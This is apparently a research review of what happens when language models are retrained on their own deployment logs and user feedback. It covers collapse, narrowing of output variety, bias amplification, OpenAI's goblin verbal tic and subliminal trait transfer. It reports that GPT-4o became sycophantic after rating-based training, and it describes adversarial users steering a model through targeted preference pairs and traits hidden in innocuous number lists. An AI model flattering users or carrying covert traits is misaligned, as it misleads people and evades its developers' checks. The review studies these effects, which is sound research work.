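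They then looked at cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real conversations, an AI judge asked to choose the better answer picked the fixed one 34% of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen had. AI judges may therefore underrate what users contribute. This could partly explain why feedback seemed to add so little when Jin and colleagues trained Llama on users' follow-up messages, since AI judges scored both main tests in that study. But the labels for real conversations are uncertain, which weakens this explanation.

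Even accurate feedback isn't always suitable for training a general model. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, her correction doesn't apply to everyone who wants a pasta recipe. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used as a filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to every user with the same question. The experiment also measured single revisions and did not train a later model on them.

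### Training on what people wrote

Training on users' messages is one way to keep recycled text out of the targets. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) did this with a chatbot for casual conversation in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. When the chatbot estimated that the person was satisfied, it saved their next reply as an example of what to say in such a conversation. Otherwise, it asked for feedback and learned to predict that feedback as a separate task. The researchers periodically retrained it on all the data, including the original conversations between people.

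This works for small talk because both speakers are doing the same thing. In an assistant's log, the user asks and the model answers, so a model trained to write the user's messages would mainly learn to make requests. Even in small talk, people don't comment on most errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an annotated sample of 100 conversations with this chatbot that contained 48 errors and 11 pieces of feedback.

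Another proposal mixes human and machine writing within the same text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, start with human-written text and have a model replace some of the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability. They show that the error stays below a fixed limit in a regression setting like the one in the accumulation proof. In their experiments, the edited text also improved models in pretraining and fine-tuning.

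Here a model edits human text, so the result does not show that users' edits to model text prevent collapse. The surprising tokens, which are most likely to preserve the tails, stay as a person wrote them. In the tenant's letter the proportions are reversed, with 380 tokens from the model and 20 from her. A rare fact or phrase that the model left out will still be missing unless she adds it. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore support keeping human text in the training mix more than they support relying on small corrections to machine text.

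*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, is a closer test of users' edits, in a tool that suggests code as people type. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it takes whatever code is now between them as the training target. A second model shortens this code to a suitable length for a suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples.

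Dong and colleagues trained a model with about seven billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. Over five months of improvements to the system, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff.

The targets contain a good deal of human writing, but also some text written by the tool, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and leave it unchanged. The paper doesn't give the proportion of each. The tool wrote about 35% of all the code in its users' sessions at the start and about 38% by the end. If this continues, each new log will contain a smaller share of code that people wrote themselves.

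The improvement can't be credited to users' edits alone. Dong and colleagues changed the filtering and the mix of examples over the same period, and the second model may have passed on some of its own preferences when it shortened the code. They also reduced the number of edits that a model predicted very poorly, reasoning that many were large pasted blocks or personal quirks. This probably removes some noise, but users are also most likely to have added new information in these edits. They acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise rather than the best solution.

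### A model that learned from its users every night

Most of these studies cover one or a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, that learned from their own work every night in 127 runs lasting up to a year. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts had succeeded, and that night the model learned to repeat them, along with recent successes from earlier days.

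Most runs used WebShop, a simulated shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and come from requests the model was not trained on. The reaction reader is a separate model that is given the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt.

| Who judged the attempts | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | not tested |
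| A program that knew the true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year |
| A rule that read the user's verdict without error | 42 | not tested |
| The model itself | 27 | not tested |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 | 5 after a year |
| Reaction reader, second version | 23 | not tested |
| Reaction reader, third version | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

Most entries are averages of four or five runs. The scores after a year come from separate runs, only one of which was for the true outcome. Both versions of the reaction reader were run with users who behaved more realistically.

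Models that judged their own work without user feedback averaged 55 after one week, then lost about half of that in the second. A developer who tested only the first week would have wrongly concluded that self-judging worked. Changing how the nightly training stored what the model had learned did not stop the decline.

The reaction reader's main problem was that it gave high scores to polite reactions even when the model had failed. In one case the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five runs with this version each trained on one to three such attempts and fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night.

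Kongsilp designed the third version to check first whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the third version's instructions included an example almost identical to the earlier failure. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

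The four successful runs then declined as well, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Clear approval was so rare that they got about two new examples a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on the true outcome. The shortage of examples may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp does not settle this. In an earlier experiment, most models with even fewer examples had kept their gains for two weeks.

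A different problem appeared in a customer-service test, where the customer could not see whether the agent had made the requested change. Customers often thanked an agent that had failed, and the reader correctly recognised their thanks as sincere. As a result, 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. Before any training, it accepted 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. By the selection formula, training on conversations accepted at those rates would divide the odds of success by five in each generation. Over 30 days, the larger model's score on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%.

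Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models that learned from a larger share of failures generally ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night's training is better evidence because every model started at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs with a reaction reader, seven included a failure in the first night's training, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never accepted any attempt to train on.

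These models were learning a narrow skill. Before training, they completed a purchase on 19% of the test tasks. After training with success judged by the true outcome, they did so on 99%, but the quality of what they bought hardly changed. A large chatbot is unlikely to lose its abilities because a user thanked it for one failure, since a company can train on millions of conversations rather than the handful available on the first night. But a larger log wouldn't remove a consistent bias. If users regularly thank a chatbot for answers they can't check, more conversations will give the next model more wrong answers labelled as good.

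## Whether selection narrows what models say

Training on the answers that users like best can make a model both more useful and less varied. Suppose users slightly prefer replies that open with "Great question". Replies without that opening may be just as good, but a developer that trains on users' choices will get fewer of them with each generation of the model. This loss of variety matters when a novelist asks for ten metaphors, but not when someone asks for the answer to a sum.

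### How a slight preference grows

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when users repeatedly choose among a model's samples. The current model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it, and the chance that a user picks it is proportional to exp(r(x)). When K is large, the next model gives x the probability

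pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over the current model's answers. This is the earlier formula for kept answers, with exp(r) in place of the keep rate.

The average of exp(r) rises in every round by its variance divided by its mean. The improvement therefore comes from differences in how much users like the answers, and selection gradually removes those differences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises to its maximum while the variance falls to zero. In theory, the model ends up giving only the best-liked answers, in the same proportions to one another as at the start, but random drift in a finite log could eliminate some of them.

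In the table's invented example, "Great question" initially opens 5% of replies and has a reward advantage of 0.2, so users would choose a reply with the phrase over an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time. In the last column, a fifth of each round's training data is fresh and contains the phrase at the original 5% rate.

| Round | Selected answers only | One fifth fresh data |
|---|---|---|
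| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 9% |
| 10 | 28% | 12% |
| 20 | 74% | 15% |
| 30 | 96% | 16% |
| Long run | 100% | 17% |

The phrase spreads more slowly if users see fewer candidates. If they chose between only two, it would appear in just over a quarter of replies after 20 generations. Twenty generations is also a long time for a commercial chatbot.

Fresh data protects variety much less when the preference is stronger. With an advantage of 0.5, the phrase would settle at 53% instead of 17%. It would still settle at 49% if the fresh data never contained it, because selection would multiply the phrase's share faster than the fresh data diluted it. With one fifth fresh data, a phrase missing from that data persists whenever its advantage is above ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

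Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from its reference data, but only if selected answers make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates users choose among. With four candidates, as in some image generators, more than three quarters of the data would have to come from elsewhere. The model may well stabilize even when this condition is not met, as it does in the illustration.

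Their experiments used small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and learned from 2,500 selected ones. When the reward favoured airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second reward favoured images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever their class. The number of images per class still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

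The second reward is closer to what might happen with a chatbot. Some topics are easier to be clear and confident about, so users who reward clear, confident answers could favor those topics without asking for fewer topics or points of view.

### What happens when users disagree

The calculation so far gives all users the same taste. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added a second group with its own reward s. If this group makes a share φ of the choices, then for large K

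pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)] + φ · exp(s(x)) / E[exp(s)]]

The formula was meant for malicious users hired by a rival company, but it works equally well for honest users who want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. If each group's preferred style has an advantage of 1, short answers settle at about 72%. If the advantage is only 0.2, long answers eventually disappear, although from an even start they lose about one percentage point in the first round.

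Mild disagreement is therefore worse for variety than strong disagreement. Users who strongly prefer long answers keep picking them even when the model produces few, so those answers stay in the training data, while users with a mild preference mostly pick whatever the model already produces. In this example, the minority's style survives only if the advantage is above about 0.41.

A minority of users who strongly dislike a phrase can also outweigh a majority who slightly prefer it. If a fifth of users never pick a reply that opens with "Great question", the phrase loses 2% to 3% of its share in each round, even if the other four fifths prefer it by 0.2.

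Wei and Zhang prove that the honest users' average reward keeps rising if the two groups' rewards are positively correlated. If they are negatively correlated, there is no such guarantee. In a test with CIFAR-10 images, simulated users ranked the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. When an attacker with a good estimate of these tastes chose which 20% of the preference pairs to target, the model produced mostly the classes that users liked least. Random changes to 20% of the pairs did less harm, and the model still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, although the results varied considerably between runs.

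Adding real images moved the model towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users wanted, so fresh data can preserve variety without correcting the reward.

An approval signal can favour bad behaviour even without an attack. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believed that the new signal, along with other changes, had contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

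Each thumbs-up may have been sincere, since people often like to hear that they are right. The episode shows that ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it involved a single update, and OpenAI blamed the reward, not the reuse of old answers. We therefore can't tell from it what would happen if the company also trained on the flattering answers that users had approved, although the reweighting formula suggests that flattery would increase with each generation.

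### Models that learn from each other's users

A developer's training data may also contain answers chosen by another product's users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's output. They prove that both models stabilize if each round contains enough real data. Their final behavior depends on both groups of users, so more selection for one model can make either model worse for its own users.

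The researchers tested this with two image generators. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. At first, each model's training data was half selected images and half real ones. They then added more selected images to the first model's data, raising their share to 60%.

When at most 30% of the first model's synthetic data came from the second model, the extra selection made the first model's images warmer, as its users wanted. In a setting where that share was larger, the extra selection made the images match those users' preferences less well. When the two models depended very heavily on each other, neither produced much that its users liked, and more selection made little difference.

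The language experiment did not show selection backfiring. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, learned to summarise long articles, and another learned to paraphrase short texts. Each trained entirely on the other's data. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, while its scores on the other's kind of text improved. The two tasks may have been too different for the models to interfere with each other.

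This problem is less of a concern for a chatbot with its own logs than for Copilot, which uses models from several companies. But the same conflict could arise within one company if it pooled logs from a companionship app, whose users want warmth, and a coding assistant, whose users want brevity. A model that can identify which product it is serving would avoid much of the conflict, but the two image generators did not have this information.

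### Do users' ideas narrow as well?

Users are the main source of fresh text in a conversation log, but they may pick up ideas and tastes from the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection model to include this effect. After each round, users' tastes move part of the way towards the average of what the model now produces. If the model trains only on selected output, almost any kind of answer can become the only kind it produces. An answer that is common and popular enough at the start becomes more common, so users come to like it more, and it becomes more common still.

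In the main experiment, users began with a preference for airplanes, which rose from about 10% of the generated images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats became the dominant class instead. When 90% of each round's data came from the original images, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares in both cases.

The experiment shows little about the effect of changing tastes. Users' tastes moved only 1% of the way in each round, and Ferbach and colleagues had already seen airplanes take over when tastes were fixed. Wei and colleagues found that the rate at which tastes changed mainly affected how fast preferences drifted, not whether one class took over.

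The mathematical guarantee is also much more conservative than the experimental results. It ensures a unique long-run outcome only if recycled data make up less than a sixth of the training set, even when users have almost no preference between answers. At the strength of preference in the experiment, the limit falls to about one recycled image in ten billion, yet the output of models trained with 10% recycled data stayed varied.

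The choice of fresh data made a clear difference. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. When half the data were fresh images spread evenly over the ten classes, all four fell below that level after 20 rounds. When only a third of the data were fresh, but the researchers had chosen the mix to protect those four classes, all four stayed above it. The second mix cost about 7% more because the researchers had assigned a higher cost to images of the protected classes. A chatbot developer could protect answers this way only if it already knew they were at risk.

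Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a similar effect in people's beliefs. They argue that a chatbot learns users' opinions, repeats them, and then treats users' agreement as new evidence. Users make the matching mistake when they treat the chatbot as an independent source. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users each give the chatbot's beliefs a weight of λ₂, and the chatbot gives each user's beliefs a weight of λ₁. If

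(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

the whole group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition would be harder to meet in a large population, because people and models would probably give each person's opinion less weight as the group grew.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and their opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and every copy was the same model.

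Qiu and colleagues drew their real-world evidence from WildChat. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, not in the chatbot's answers, and focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion. If newer models reinforce what people already believe, variety should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one.

They found a downward change at all three version switches they could examine, but the longer trends were mixed. Over the whole period, variety in these ideas fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. The estimated change after version switches was downward for all six measures of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for their preferred measure was not (p = 0.07). They call the evidence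 early-stage and say they can't be certain what caused the drops.

A new version of a model might, for example, attract different people or handle different tasks, and either could change the mix of ideas in the log without changing anyone's mind. Qiu and colleagues also didn't establish that OpenAI trained the new versions on WildChat conversations. They assumed that OpenAI's other users had similar conversations and that those conversations influenced the new versions.

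Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give further reason for caution, because they show that a log can change considerably while the people in it stay much the same. They followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little. The user population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. They measured features such as sentence length and type of task, not political or moral ideas.

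Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with a later and larger release of WildChat, which had an unusually high share of expert users and automated requests. Text generation rose from 23% to 55% of tasks, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. The number of conversations jumped later in the data because of large batches of near-identical prompts, so the main analysis used only conversations from before September 2024.

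The sample in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* probably ends before the largest of these jumps, and it excludes almost 98,000 conversations that looked automated. Neither fact makes the remaining users typical, so a change among them may not reflect the change among ChatGPT's users in general that the argument requires.

### How similar are current models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. More generally, they argued that a model tends to repeat itself and that different models tend to give similar answers.

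In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged both the example and the original study's measure of similarity. They repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had another model label the metaphors in each answer. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

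Even after the correction, the models' answers were very similar. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. In a set of the original study's answers from 43 other models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so these figures overstate how repetitive the models are on other subjects.

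Their criticism of the similarity scores is more damaging. The original study converted each answer into a vector and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median score of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, so a fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8.

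Some of the effect remains, since the original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Both used top-p sampling at 0.9, which probably hides some of the variety the models still have.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, which suggests that at least some unusual answers had become less likely but had not disappeared. This matters for recycled logs because a developer can ask a model for less obvious answers and train its successor on them only while the model can still produce them.

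### Preference training narrows models without recycled logs

The similarity of current models can't show whether recycled logs are to blame, because ordinary preference training can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the starting model.

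Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection with many candidates produce exactly the same distribution as one run of this preference training with β = 1/t. In the illustration, 20 rounds of recycling raised the share of replies with "Great question" from 5% to 74%. A single round of preference training with β = 0.05 would do the same, even if the developer had never used an old answer as a training target. Someone who saw only the finished model couldn't tell which process had produced it.

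Preference training and training on user-selected answers may differ in how they narrow a model's output over successive generations. A developer that starts each generation from the same pretrained model and uses the same reward and the same β gets the same amount of narrowing every time. If the developer instead trains on the previous chatbot's answers that users selected, each generation starts from a distribution that has already narrowed and narrows it again. Preference training on top of these recycled answers would add to the effect.

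None of the chatbot studies above separates the two causes. *Artificial Hivemind* compared finished models, not successive generations trained on logs. Similarity between different companies' models is especially weak evidence, because the models may have learned from much of the same web text and from people with similar tastes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* measured what users wrote, not what models said. The image experiments followed successive generations, but used artificial rewards and only a few classes. Briesch and colleagues found that variety fell without preference training when they trained a model in a loop on logical expressions, but the model was tiny and they sampled from it at a low temperature.

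A developer could separate the causes by training two successors from the same base model, with the same requests and preference training. One would learn from logged answers that users had selected, and the other from answers that people had written for the purpose. If the first successor's answers became less varied over several generations and the second's did not, recycling would be the likely cause. To find out how much of the loss came from users' choices, the developer would also need a third successor trained on unselected logged answers. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised tests of feedback between models and users, because they have longer records of the same people and can control which version each person sees.

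## How an earlier model's quirks persist and grow

An answer that contains a word the model overuses can still be correct, helpful and well written, so standard quality tests tend to miss such quirks. Measures of how varied the answers are tend to miss them too. On one view of recycled text, inherited habits are therefore a more practical danger than general decline, because a new model could score as well as its predecessor while repeating that model's quirks more often. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, whose models began to mention goblins far too often.

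### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

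The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

The instructions explain only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward to train its models in the Nerdy style. It audited answers produced during reinforcement learning, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers given with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers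 given without them.

OpenAI describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain the tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the tic more likely again.

GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". A wider search found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

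OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Based on OpenAI's percentages, retiring the personality alone should have removed about two thirds of the goblin mentions, and mentions did drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, as a workaround. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans mentions of any creature unless the user's request clearly calls for them.

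The case is good evidence that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's answers in others, because OpenAI tracked that change during training. It is weaker evidence about recycling, because OpenAI didn't publish how many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained creatures, or compare GPT-5.5 with a model trained without them. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the same faulty reward, which could have increased mentions of goblins without any reused text. The reused text that OpenAI describes was written by models during training, and OpenAI doesn't say that users' conversations carried the habit.

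### Could conversation logs carry a habit?

User logs could probably pass an earlier model's quirks on to a later one. ChatGPT's logs from those months must contain the same mentions of goblins, and fine-tuning works the same way whether a model wrote the example for a user or during training.

Training on a log can also spread a habit to more users without making it more common overall. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a new model on a random sample of ChatGPT's answers but left out the personality instructions. If the new model reproduced the sample perfectly but had no information about who had chosen the Nerdy personality, it would mention goblins at the average rate for everyone. By OpenAI's percentages, people who had never chosen Nerdy would see goblins about 2.9 times as often as before. Keeping the instructions in the training examples as masked context should reduce this spread, though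 goblin mentions also spread to non-Nerdy answers when the instructions were included.

The reweighting that spread "Great question" could then make goblins more common if users slightly preferred answers with them, or rarer if users found them annoying.

A habit can persist from one version of a model to the next without being passed on through logs, because both versions may have acquired it in the same pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a bias deep if a model keeps giving the same answer when the question changes form, and shallow if it doesn't. A model that always names the monarch when asked for a random butterfly has a deep bias. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2, most deep bias was present after pretraining, while shallow bias grew in every later stage. Further fine-tuning reduced deep bias by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for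 shallow bias. Two chatbots built on the same pretrained model could therefore share a persistent quirk even if neither was trained on the other's answers.

To test whether logs pass quirks to later models, a developer could use the system prompt to add a harmless phrase to a random share of live answers. Because the phrase would come from the prompt, no reward would ever have favoured it. The developer would then fine-tune one successor on those conversations and another on the rest, starting from the same base model. If only the first successor used the phrase without the prompt, it must have learned the phrase from the logs.

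### When a bias grows and when it only persists

Even if a habit passes through the logs, it may stay at the same frequency. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that whether a habit grows depends on whether the model's outputs match the data it learned from.

They give the example of photographs of women who, judging by the picture alone, could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely label calls every woman a nurse, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A model that samples labels in the training proportions calls two thirds of the women nurses, so the bias stays the same.

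Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's outputs is, on average, within δ of the bias in its training data. In each round of their loop, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the next model trains on everything so far. If δ doesn't rise as the data grow, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human data by more than

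(m + k)/m · δ

The limit above comes from assuming that the model always adds the full δ to D, the extra bias that its training data have already gained. The new machine labels then have an extra bias of D + δ, and the new human labels have none. In the long run, the average extra bias of the new labels must equal D, so D = k(D + δ)/(m + k). This gives D = kδ/m, and adding the model's own δ gives the limit.

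If δ is one percentage point and people label half of the new examples, the bias can reach at most two points. The limit rises to five points if they label a fifth, and there is no limit if they label none.

In the first experiment, an image classifier learned from a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. When 80% of the new data had machine labels, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Meanwhile, the dataset grew tenfold and the classifier's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have seen only improvement.

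The other two experiments had larger biases. In one, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities, such as cooking, for which about 70% of the human labels were female. In the other, GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, and machine-written text made up 80% of the new data. GPT-2 generated its text with either top-p sampling at 0.9 or beam search, which looks for the most likely text.

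| What the researchers measured | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled female, 50% machine labels | 90% | 95% |
| People labelled female, 80% machine labels | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic texts, sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic texts, beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |

In the photographs, ordinary training increased the gender skew more than recycling did. The first model had already turned a 70% female share into 90% before it labelled any new data. Recycling added another five to seven points, and activities with mostly male labels also became more male.

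The quotation marks are closer to a chatbot's verbal tic. Under beam search they multiplied beyond the theoretical limit, because a language model using beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Amplification can also look like an improvement. Under beam search the toxic share fell further below the 23% in the human text, a change most developers would welcome.

Taori and Hashimoto largely prevented the growth by training GPT-2 for five times as many passes, until its most likely text resembled samples from its training data. The last model used 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. But its perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, which no chatbot developer would accept.

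Chatbots usually fail the calibration condition by design, because reward training is meant to move a model's answers away from the frequencies in its fine-tuning data. The limit also treats δ as a fixed amount, but a reward may multiply a habit. Suppose that reward training doubles the frequency of a rare word in every generation. A model first fine-tuned on human answers then uses the word at twice the human rate. If half of each later fine-tuning set is human and half comes from the latest logs, the next three models use it at three, four and five times the human rate, and the growth continues for as long as the word stays rare. If three quarters of each set is human, the word settles at three times the human rate. Removing the reward would stop the growth, but a model that trained only on the latest logs and copied them exactly would keep using the word at the frequency it had reached.

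### When a model changes who uses it

Biases can also grow because a model drives some users away. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a group that gets worse answers asks fewer questions, so the next training set contains less of what that group wanted. "Performative" here means that using a model changes the data its developer later collects.

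The researchers had no access to real users' choices, so they imposed the change themselves. In the main experiment, a first model learned from 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning American news articles. Each later model learned from its predecessor's continuations of articles, and the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning articles by the same amount each time. A classifier then judged the political lean of the models' continuations of 1,000 test articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning.

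The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after three further generations. Another program scored fluency from 0 to 3. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Training | Right-leaning text | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 55.9% | 2.54 | 58.2% |
| Model-written text, each model continuing from the last | 71.4% | 2.25 | 56.5% |
| Model-written text, restarting from the base model | 64.9% | 2.34 | 56.6% |
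| Real articles, each model continuing from the last | 59.8% | 2.58 | 58.4% |
| Real articles, restarting from the base model | 60.9% | 2.45 | 58.4% |

The real articles shifted politically in the same way, so that shift alone explains only four or five points of the increase. The rest came from training on model-written text, which did more harm when each model continued training from the previous one.

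MMLU fell by less than two points while right-leaning text rose by more than 15 points, which fits the view that general tests miss this kind of change. But fluency also fell noticeably, so a developer who examined the text would have had some warning. Oddly, the first model wrote mostly right-leaning text after learning from mostly left-leaning articles. The base model might already have leaned right, or the classifier might make mistakes, in which case the later increases are less certain too.

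Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, an earlier GPT-2 study on which Wang and colleagues built, gives better evidence that bias and general decline are separate problems. It reports that the model's political skew grew with each training cycle even when the researchers kept model collapse under control.

Wang and colleagues tested models on two other tasks. In the first, models increasingly preferred uncreative answers as creative-writing prompts became rarer. The raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, but the researchers stretched them over a wider scale, which makes the change look larger than it was. In the second, the gap between accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems narrowed, but the models were getting worse at mathematics overall, so this was hardly an improvement in fairness.

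Keeping all the earlier data slowed the growth of political bias but didn't stop it. On the creative-writing task, it worked almost as well as using real data. The researchers also tried a method in which they generated four candidates for each prompt, scored them for fluency and similarity to the real continuation, and took more examples from the neglected group. Of the methods they tried, this one worked best on the news task and second best on the creative one. A chatbot developer would find it hard to copy because most logged requests have no human-written answer for comparison.

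### Traits that pass through unrelated text

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the data contained the word. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) showed that a model can also acquire a trait from text that doesn't mention it.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as pandas, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. When they asked for its favourite animal, it named pandas more often than a control student trained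 on ordinary number lists.

Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher instructed to love him did so in about 78%. The training data showed almost no visible sign of the teachers' preferences. A simple classifier trained to separate the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

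The effect was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Sometimes it reversed. Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

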